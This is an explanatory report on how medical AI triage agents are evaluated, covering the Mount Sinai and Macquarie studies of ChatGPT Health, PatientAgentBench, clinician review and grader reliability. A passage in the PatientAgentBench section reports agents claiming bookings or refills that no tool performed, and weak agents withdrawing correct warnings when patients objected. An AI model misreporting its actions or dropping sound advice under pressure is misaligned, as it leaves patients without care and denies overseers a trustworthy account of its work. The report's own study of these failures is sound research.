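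Both agents are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but the uniform agent leaves five times as many patients with wrong advice. It has the same confidence in every case, so its answers in the 100 cases it hands over are no more likely to be wrong than its other answers. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) measures both coverage and retained accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent keeps without review, which is 90% for both agents here. Retained accuracy is the share of those kept cases that the agent gets right, which is 95% for the uniform agent and 99% for the sorting agent.

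An overconfident agent is worse than either. If its stated confidence is 99% for all 1,000 patients, a rule to hand over any case below 90% never applies, and all 50 errors reach patients.

Even high confidence in a diagnosis can also be too low for safety. For example, an agent may be rightly 97% sure that a patient has reflux, with a 3% chance that she is having a heart attack. If missing a heart attack is considered as bad as 100 needless hospital visits, she should go to hospital. The rule for deferral must therefore account for how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is.

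### Twenty-three missed emergencies, all with high confidence

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases, whose urgency often can't be determined from blood tests and vital signs. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. A language model then wrote four vignettes for each combination, one per level of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment, for a total of 112. In each trial, a chatbot received one message containing all the relevant facts, then chose a level of urgency, gave its reasons and rated its confidence.

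The chatbots undertriaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the trials reused the same 28 vignettes. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases independently. Across the vignettes that at least 75% of raters considered emergencies, the chatbots missed the emergency in 8.1% of trials.

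Confidence was high in 95.6% of the ratings, including those for all 23 missed emergencies, so sending low-confidence cases to a clinician would have caught none of them. The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy overall. The chatbots chose the wrong level in 786 of 1,674 trials. Even if every answer rated below "high" was wrong, at least 44% of the high-confidence answers were wrong too. Of the 786 wrong choices, 763 were too urgent.

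Repeating the question would probably not have exposed many of the misses, because the chatbots gave very similar answers when sent the same message three times. Their written reasons were more useful, showing that the chatbots often identified that a person had deteriorated severely or could no longer protect themselves, but chose a lower level because the person was not suicidal or violent. A developer who reads such reasons can correct the instructions.

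The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved on reworded messages about the same cases without more missed emergencies, but it is unknown whether the adjustment would work on new cases. Every message was also complete, so the test left out the hardest part of a real conversation. Someone in a manic episode may write only about a brilliant business plan, and an agent would have to recognise that as a possible symptom.

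### Judging the evidence instead of the answer

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tried a different signal. They had the model judge whether the facts collected were enough to support a diagnosis, without showing it the diagnosis. The method has five steps:

1. An agent running on a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, takes a history and orders tests until it is ready to submit a diagnosis.
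2. The software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, leaving only the history, examination findings and test results.
3. The same model rates this evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the probability that the model gives to each level.
4. The software corrects these probabilities for the model's general preference for certain levels, which it measures with inputs that contain no evidence.
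5. It combines them into a score, accepts the half of the cases with the highest scores and sends the rest to a clinician.

The score is an average of the five levels, weighted by their corrected probabilities:

**Score = 0 × p₁ + 0.25 × p₂ + 0.5 × p₃ + 0.75 × p₄ + 1 × p₅**

Hiding the diagnosis matters because a fluent explanation can make weak evidence look convincing. The main test used 551 hospital cases covering seven acute conditions. The agent diagnosed 84.0% of all cases correctly, and 98.9% of those in the accepted half. Of its 88 errors, 85 were in the cases sent to the clinician for review, where almost one in three diagnoses was wrong.

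Other signals worked less well or needed more computing. Accepting the half of cases in which the model assigned the highest probability to its written diagnosis yielded 89.8% accuracy. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence as a number, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, so no cut-off could separate the top half. Running the whole consultation five times and checking whether the diagnoses agreed also reached 98.9%, but needed five times the computing.

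The score worked much less well on some other cases:

| Cases | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Nine groups of medical specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, without radiologists' conclusions | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Liver cancer, without any imaging reports | 79.0% | 84.6% |

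One reason is that an agent can misread good evidence. A patient with an inflamed gallbladder received a high score of 0.85, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, a less serious gallstone problem. It got the diagnosis right in four further runs, so a vote would have corrected the error. Across the abdominal pain cases, agreement over five runs raised accuracy in the accepted half to 99.0%. Repetition didn't help in the specialty cases, where the agent often reached a different wrong diagnosis each time, or in the liver cases without imaging, where it tended to repeat the same wrong one.

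Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital first test the system on its own cases. The hospital decides in advance what share of cases to accept, and the lower end of the interval for accuracy on those cases must reach 95%. If a single run misses this target, the hospital can try five runs where time allows. If five runs also miss it, clinicians review every case. In simulations on the specialty cases, this procedure always ended in full review, even after the researchers lowered the target to 90%.

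An agent on a patient's phone usually has no scans or blood tests, so its performance may be closer to the bottom row of the table. The study also measured diagnosis, not level of care. Three errors among about 275 accepted cases is a good result only if none of the three patients was in danger.

### Leaving the advice to a physician

Google's physician-centred version of AMIE, by Vedadi and colleagues, withholds all individual advice until a physician approves it, so it doesn't have to choose which cases to hand over. Because patients will press for answers, a second agent checks AMIE's replies and can revise each one up to three times. When a simulated patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities.

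Read literally, the ban on individual advice would stop the agent from telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. A product built this way would need an exception for emergencies.

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban as AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate group of physicians judged the results.

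| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE also covered 64.2% of the red flags on the examiners' checklists, more than either group of clinicians. The comparison favours the agent, because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians normally discuss diagnoses as they go. The study is good evidence that AMIE can follow the procedure, but weak evidence that it takes better histories than clinicians do in ordinary practice. Google's parent company funded the study and employed all its authors.

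The physicians' review, which is supposed to make the design safe, did not reliably help. Their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Independent evaluators judged that 43.3% of the messages had not received appropriate edits. This may be partly because AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left more room to worsen them than to improve them. The reviewing physicians also had no specific training for the task.

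Review took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients.

In the later Boston study by Brodeur and colleagues, a physician supervised each chat live over a shared screen, so the study did not test whether a physician who reads the case afterwards would catch the agent's errors. About 7% of enrolled patients could not complete the study because of problems with their devices.

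### When the agent can act

An agent that books appointments or requests medicines can do harm before anyone reads its notes. PatientAgentBench, by Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon, tests this kind of agent. Each of its 1,200 scenarios has a synthetic patient record, and two thirds involve several conditions or medicines. The agent has 15 tools for managing appointments, prescriptions, virtual visits and the patient's profile. The tools act on a simulated clinic, where a booked slot is unavailable to later requests. The simulated patients' personalities include anxious, terse and sceptical, and a conversation can last up to 15 turns.

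The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each of the ten models passed on each of the six dimensions.

| Model | Triage | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Task completion | Helpfulness | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
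| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60 | 91 | 89 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 80 | 73 | 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 94 | 95 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 79 | 72 | 99 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32 | 56 | 58 | 93 | 89 | 69 |

The triage pass rates are somewhat inflated because a conversation that offered little to triage received a default score of 4 out of 5, which is a pass. The rates among patients who needed triage must be lower. A model can also do well on other measures and still triage poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on clinical safety in 94% of conversations but on triage in only 36%, a much lower triage pass rate than that of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

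Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. They did worse when a patient made an administrative request. Vatanparvar and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to change pharmacy but also has worsening symptoms, takes several medicines and has a record of suicidal thoughts. Agents often handled such requests without asking any clinical questions. The four strongest models all scored lower on changes to a patient's profile than on health concerns. Agents could ask one question about new or worsening symptoms, which would take seconds, without conducting a full interview.

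Some agents reported actions they had never performed. Qwen3-Next-80B frequently told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when no tool had run, so a patient could wait for medicine that nobody had ordered. Low overall ability does not fully explain this error, because GPT-OSS-120B was also weak but rarely made it. The strongest models never reported completing a task without using the tool, but some Claude models told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3. Ordinary program code could prevent both errors by allowing a confirmation only if the tool's log contains the action, and by copying the date from the log.

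The weakest agents sometimes gave a correct warning and then withdrew it when the patient objected. An agent should change the level of care it recommends only if the objection contains new evidence, such as that the pain started after a fall, and not because the patient says "I don't want to go to hospital". Testers can check this by running a case twice, with and without an objection that adds no facts. Triage scores fell the most with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, even for strong models.

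With explicit instructions on how to screen patients and stay safe, an agent did much better, passing on every dimension in nearly 99% of conversations. But the researchers wrote those instructions in response to failures on their own benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on a different test.

### Does a clinician in the loop make the agent safe?

A common reply to these failures is that a clinician will catch them, and the prescribing pilots in Utah begin with such a check. The argument needs three premises:

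1. The clinician sees the case before the error can harm the patient.
2. The clinician has the facts needed to notice the error.
3. The clinician judges the case independently and does not simply agree with the agent.

If any of them is false for a particular patient, the error gets through.

Some services get a clinician to the case quickly. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the health company Alan. General practitioners must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. The service also keeps high-risk conversations away from the agent. Clinicians must therefore always be available, which limits how many patients the service can accept.

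An ordinary clinic is slower. According to *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, medical assistants or care coordinators typically read patients' messages first, and physicians' inboxes are already full of laboratory results and refill requests. The backlog is concentrated in clinics that serve areas with too few primary care providers. A clinic could put urgent cases first, but if it ranks them by the level of care the agent chose, the clinician will see undertriaged patients last, even though they most need a correction. An agent that invents bookings could also claim to have messaged the doctor when it hasn't, and the clinician would then never see the patient's case.

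The evidence on whether clinicians have the facts they need is more favourable. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, physicians could read the full transcript beside the note, and they consistently corrected details AMIE had made up. Independent evaluators found too little information for a decision in only 6.7% of AMIE's cases. But one of its notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician reading only the note could not have noticed this error. Even a full transcript can't contain the answer to a question the agent never asked. If the man with the head injury never mentioned his blood thinner, the reviewer has to suspect the omission and contact him.

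The premise that reviewing physicians exercise independent judgement has the most evidence against it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these four drafts, and only one physician corrected them all. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

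Experience and training offer clinicians limited protection against wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Physicians who could consult ChatGPT advice containing planted errors reasoned significantly less well than those who could consult error-free advice, even though using it was optional.

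Other results show that clinicians don't accept everything an AI drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. They may still have rejected good drafts and used bad ones, and the unused drafts added to their reading.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

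Sources made the physicians more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of the sources supported the AI. If at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but an agent that cites a guideline for its advice may be harder to correct when it has misapplied that guideline. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a related experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI advice from reducing clinicians' accuracy.

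Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the agent's diagnosis from the reviewer by default and showing only the evidence. This should encourage independent judgement, but it takes more time and loses the corrections a good agent could offer. Clinicians could instead record their own opinion before seeing the agent's. That alone doesn't solve the problem, because the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues worked in that order and many still abandoned right answers.

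Review catches a missed emergency only when all three premises hold, so their rates multiply. Suppose a clinician sees 90% of an agent's missed emergencies in time, has the necessary facts in 80% of those, and overrules the agent in one third of the cases where both conditions are met. One third is about the rate at which physicians in Biro and colleagues' study corrected errors. Review would then catch 24% of the misses and reduce the urgent undertriage rate of Verily's agent from 6.9% to 5.2%, still above the company's limit. If clinicians overruled the agent in nine of ten such cases instead, the rate would fall to 2.4%. The 90% and 80% are invented, and the one-third rate may be too low because clinicians may be more alert to emergencies than to errors in routine messages. A company can replace all three figures with measurements by planting known errors in a simulated review queue and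 counting how many its clinicians correct in time.

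## Whether a test result describes the agent or the test

Undertriage rates, completeness scores and the share of errors that reviewers catch all depend on the test as well as the agent. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it. For a doctor agent, that claim is usually about patients, so the test has to resemble real use in the ways that matter. A difference between the test and real use matters if removing it could change the score enough to change the decision about the agent. Whether the agent may ask a simulated patient a question makes a large difference, while whether she has a surname probably makes none.

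A test result can be valid for one claim and not for another. For example, a high score on complete written cases is evidence of how well an agent decides, but not of how well it questions patients. A dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT Health shows how much this distinction can matter.

### The Mount Sinai study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They sent each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, producing 960 responses. Across the 16 messages, they varied the patient's race and sex,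 whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious.

Each message asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). It told the chatbot to use only the information given, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level:

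| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Too little care | Too much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

The study's abstract gives the shares of correct answers, 35% and 48%, directly after a phrase about the most dangerous failures, so they are easy to mistake for error rates. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to evaluate such tools, mistakenly reports them as the rates of overtriage and undertriage. The true error rates are 64.8% and 51.6%. The overtriage was mostly by one level, and the chatbot sent none of the patients who could stay at home to an emergency department.

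The abstract also reports that advice shifted when family or friends played down the symptoms. This result comes from the other half of the vignettes, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable. The recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without. But 30 of the 32 shifts with a remark stayed within the acceptable range, and only 21 of all 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Among patients who clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, the undertriage rate was 13.4% with a remark and 17.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. The study therefore shows that a remark can change the chatbot's advice in borderline cases, but provides little evidence that remarks made the advice dangerous.

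The results on suicide alerts are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that links to a crisis line, and according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses about suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about an overdose, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only his symptoms and history. It never appeared when the message also included normal laboratory results, although he was in just as much danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the alerts as inverted because they appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. The alerts were clearly inconsistent, but the evidence that they were inverted comes largely from two of the seven scenarios.

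### Thirty-three responses about two illnesses

The 51.6% figure comes from 64 responses about two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of them, including 28 of the 32 responses about asthma and 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis.

The choice of illnesses largely determined the result. The researchers later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the chatbot recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Pooling these four illnesses with the original two, ketoacidosis and asthma, would give an undertriage rate of 17%. If the original test had paired ketoacidosis with stroke instead of asthma, the rate would have been 8%. None of these figures estimates the share of real emergencies that the chatbot would miss, because the illnesses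 were not a random sample of those its users have.

Sending each vignette 16 times gives a good idea of how the chatbot handles those two illnesses but very little idea of how it handles any others. A journal reviewer objected, in the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the study, that 960 responses were not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affected the answers.

Before publication, the reviewers also questioned forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter. The researchers replied that fixed answers make scoring reproducible, and added the format to the paper's limitations. They also argued that the chatbot would be unlikely to do better in practice, because real patients give messier information than a vignette. Their own results cast doubt on this, since the chatbot undertriaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when it had the laboratory results, and in none when it had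 only the symptoms and history. It apparently treated some of the extra information, such as normal potassium, as reassuring.

The asthma failure still deserves attention because the chatbot noted that the patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because he could still speak in full sentences. Other results also suggest that it leaned towards waiting. In borderline cases from 12 scenarios, where either a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department was acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

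### The reply from Macquarie University

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the product is built for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who reran the published cases, let the model respond freely, and found that it responded with a request for more context in over 80% of the apparently concerning ones. That is a good reason to doubt the 51.6% figure, but the quoted statement includes no figure for what the model recommended once the patient had answered, so it doesn't show whether the advice was safe.

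Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University tested the effect of the format directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They began with 17 new scenarios and five models. Each model assessed one scenario, an asthma attack, 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 16% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 24% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could write freely, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The ban on questions, the word limit and the instruction to use only the information in the message made much less difference.

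This result suggests that the forced letter caused the failures and that ordinary conversation would remove them. An earlier version of the paper drew roughly that conclusion. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeated the test with the original 60 vignettes, the direction reversed. They tested six models in four formats, using either the original wording or a version rewritten as a patient might put it:

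| Wording | Answer | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |

This is partly because the four-level scale has no level for same-day care. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no laboratory results to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The language models that graded the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. They often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as undertriage. Every free-text miss on the four emergency vignettes was same-day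 advice of this kind. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

Forcing a model to answer with a letter can make it look worse or better. Doing so removed sound advice from the answer to the new asthma case, and it turned hedged advice on ketoacidosis into the answer that the test counted as correct.

### Why neither result settles the question

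Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that, in January 2026, ChatGPT Health could advise a patient with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day or two, and that its suicide banner was unreliable. They did not show that it misses half of all emergencies. The Macquarie researchers did not test the banner, so their reply does not affect the finding that it was unreliable.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the undertriage rate on the same four vignettes can range from 17% to 50% depending on the format. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in Australia, so their results don't establish that it is safe, or even that the format caused its errors. ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, while most of the six models they tested were larger and used extended reasoning. They also collected a new answer in each format, so the differences in the undertriage rate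 reflect both changes in the advice and changes in how graders scored it.

The 17% figure may be too low, because the replication left out the misleading remarks. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight versions without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16. The fairest comparison between the two studies uses only the plain version of each emergency vignette, without a remark or an obstacle to care. On those, ChatGPT Health undertriaged 25%, compared with 17% for the six models, but the difference means very little because the 25% is one of only four answers.

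Neither study let the conversation continue. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every agent can ask questions and receive the same facts. The agent's final recommendation would be a better measure of its triage than either its first reply or a forced choice of letter.

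The Mount Sinai researchers do not appear to have published a separate reply to the Macquarie paper. They plan to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The product has changed since January. In July OpenAI announced "Health in ChatGPT", a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

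Results for newer models are encouraging, but they come from different kinds of tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians who compared 3,500 responses judged that GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags or referrals less often than older models and than physicians writing their own answers, but it gives no undertriage rate. Xiao and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of high-risk questions about breathing problems, far below the earlier 51.6%, but their test also used different cases and free-text answers that physicians scored. Only a test of the old and new products on the same cases, in the same format, could show how much of the difference is real improvement.

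### Choosing the cases

Test cases often come from textbooks or from a clinician's idea of a typical patient. In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) point out that such cases are clearer than the vague complaints people bring to a symptom checker. The people who write them also often know things the patient wouldn't, such as the final diagnosis or examination results. Kopka and Feufel recommend sampling real cases, with common and rare complaints in realistic proportions.

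Real records also have gaps. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* builds cases from assessments by 116117, the German medical on-call service. The cases represent people who used that service, not everyone who was ill. They can contain only symptoms from the service's fixed lists, and many details, such as age and duration, are given in broad ranges. A patient who describes chest pressure as "a bit of wind" would be hard to reconstruct from such a record.

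A realistic sample also contains very few emergencies. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume that 0.5% of the problems people bring to a symptom checker are acute and life-threatening. If a symptom checker were 90% accurate on these cases, a study would need 310 of them to estimate that accuracy to within about five percentage points, and would have to collect 62,000 episodes of illness to find that many. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 vignettes, because one person can write and enter that many in a reasonable time. At a rate of 0.5%, a representative set of 45 would most likely contain no life-threatening illness.

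A team can also choose cases by starting from a hazard analysis, a safety engineering exercise that lists how a product could harm someone. MATRIX, a framework for testing clinical conversation agents, derives its cases from such an analysis. For example, one hazard might be that an agent sends a patient home after a head injury without learning that he takes a blood thinner. The team would then write cases in which the patient doesn't mention the blood thinner.

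This method ensures that the test includes dangerous situations that a random sample would probably miss, but only those the team has thought of. The failure rate on these cases doesn't estimate the rate among patients, because the team chose them for how dangerous they are, not how often they occur. A developer needs hazard cases to find out whether the agent can handle known dangers, and a realistic sample to estimate how often it will be wrong.

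### Patients who answer too well

A simulated patient can make an agent look better than it is by answering every question clearly and truthfully. Verily's simulator in Patwardhan's study kept to the written case, and simulated participants in the Oxford study did far better than human ones.

Language models can also change a case while putting it into a patient's words. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told a model to rewrite the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes without adding or removing facts, and a physician compared each rewrite with its source. Fifty-three of the 60 scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for sounding like a patient. But eight had changed the content or the apparent urgency, four of them by softening signs of danger. The researchers replaced all eight. Without that check, they could have blamed the agents for missing warning signs that the rewriting had softened.

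Generated cases can also be too easy. The ketoacidosis case among the 17 new scenarios described three days without insulin, vomiting, rapid breathing and fruity breath. The Mount Sinai patient was only thirsty and slightly nauseated, and could still keep water down. All five models recognised the new case every time, but this is little evidence of how they would handle the subtler one.

Testers can easily make simulated patients somewhat more realistic. Kopka and Feufel advise people who enter cases into symptom checkers to choose "not sure" when the vignette doesn't contain the answer, instead of guessing. A simulated patient could do the same, and could sometimes answer only one of two questions, as real users do. Testers should then have the agent interview some real people and compare how often it obtains the decisive facts from them and from the simulated patients.

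### Doctors who disagree about the right answer

Other physicians may not accept a reference standard even when the physicians who set it agree with one another. At Mount Sinai, three physicians assigned the levels of care independently and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.90). But all three co-wrote the study and worked from the same guidelines, which one of them had compiled, so some of their agreement may come from those guidelines.

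Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked the physician who checked the grading at Macquarie to review 15 contested answers again, judging separately what the model had recommended and what the patient needed. The physician agreed with at least one of the two language-model graders about the model's recommendation in all 15 cases. But the physician's opinion of what the patient needed fell within the range accepted at Mount Sinai in only six. The disagreement was therefore mostly about medicine, not about how to read the answers. The physician also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient without measurements. If the physician is right, much of the 51.6% consists of reasonable advice.

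This evidence comes from one physician, who was also an author, and from answers the researchers had selected for being difficult, so it doesn't show that the Mount Sinai standard is wrong. To reduce dependence on a single group, Kopka and Feufel recommend two separate panels of physicians who settle their differences by discussion. Testers should also keep the original votes, because the discussion can hide how close the decision was. Patwardhan could show how much Verily's error rates depended on the choice of physician only because he had the individual votes.

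### Language models as graders

Clinicians can't read thousands of conversations for every new version, so testers often use a language model as a grader to score the system's answers. The evidence on how well such graders match clinicians is mixed. In PatientAgentBench, agreement ranged from 79% to 93%. In a comparison of 40 cases, Heerschap and colleagues found only limited agreement between automated scores and clinicians' ratings of triage advice. At Macquarie, two graders disagreed on 11.5% of free-text answers, and on 11 of 24 answers in a set the researchers had chosen to include difficult ones.

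A grader can be useless even if it usually agrees with clinicians. Suppose 3% of an agent's conversations contain a dangerous error. A grader that passes every conversation will agree with clinicians 97% of the time and find none of the errors. Now suppose a better grader is right about 95% of the dangerous conversations and 95% of the safe ones. Out of every hundred conversations, it will wrongly flag almost five safe ones, which raises the measured error rate to 7.7%, more than twice the true figure. The agent would then fail a test with a 5% limit, even though its true error rate is well below that.

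The useful figures are therefore the share of dangerous errors the grader finds and the share of safe conversations it flags by mistake. A tester can measure both by having clinicians grade a sample that contains many known errors. If clinicians also read every flagged conversation, they can remove the false alarms, but they won't see the errors the grader missed.

Errors are especially hard to find when the grader shares the agent's weaknesses. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, GPT-5.2 powered one of the two triage tools, its simulated patient and the grader. If GPT-5.2 tends to treat a dangerous symptom as harmless, the agent may ignore it, and the grader may then approve the advice. Using another company's model as the grader reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models trained on similar text can have similar weaknesses.

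Scoring rules can also favour the company that wrote them. Kucharski describes a *Nature Medicine* paper in which general models beat specialist medical tools on tests that included HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark. The peer reviewers objected that the benchmark design, scoring and model training had a common origin, and the researchers added another test.

### Cases the model has seen before

Contamination means test cases have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out for a new patient. OpenEvidence, one of the specialist companies that did badly in that paper, complained that general models had already been trained on the questions and answers in common medical benchmarks. Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. The complaint, as he quotes it, includes no estimate of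 how many points the leak added.

The same problem could affect the ChatGPT Health dispute. Ramaswamy and colleagues publicly released their vignettes and the chatbot's responses, which made the Macquarie replication possible. But the training data of a model trained after February 2026 may include the cases and the articles about them. If a new version of ChatGPT Health tells the asthma patient to go to hospital, it might have become better at recognising breathing failure, or it might have learned this one case.

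A tester can check for contamination by writing new cases about the same illnesses with different details, then comparing the scores. A lower score on the new cases could mean that the model saw the published cases in training, or that the new cases are harder. To find out which, the tester can run an older model, trained before the original cases became public. Suppose the older model scores 80% on both sets, while the newer model scores 95% on the published cases and 82% on the new ones. Then the new cases are probably not harder, and most of the newer model's apparent improvement comes from having seen the published ones. The tester should keep the new cases unpublished so that they remain useful, but should let an independent group inspect them.

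### What a report should disclose

Kopka and Feufel designed the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF) to make studies of symptom checkers and language models easier to compare. The table compares SCARF's main requirements with what the Mount Sinai researchers did.

| SCARF | Mount Sinai study |
|---|---|
| Define the use and the people it concerns | Advice to the public on urgency, as a stress test |
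| Sample cases that represent those people | Clinicians wrote the cases |
| Have two physician panels set the correct answers | Three physicians judged separately, then reached a consensus |
| Have at least two people enter every case | Five people shared the work and sent each message once |
| Report accuracy for each level and the direction of errors | Reported |
| Test whether people decide better with the tool | Not tested |

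SCARF was published only a month before the study, and a stress test doesn't need a representative sample. Still, the comparison shows which claims the study can support. The study can reveal a dangerous failure, but it can't estimate how often users would encounter it.

Under SCARF, researchers should also check whether their results change when they group the levels of care differently. In the Macquarie replication, counting same-day advice as emergency care would reduce undertriage in the free-text answers from 50% to zero. Neither figure is correct for every patient, and reporting both shows readers that the result depends on how safe it is to wait until later the same day.

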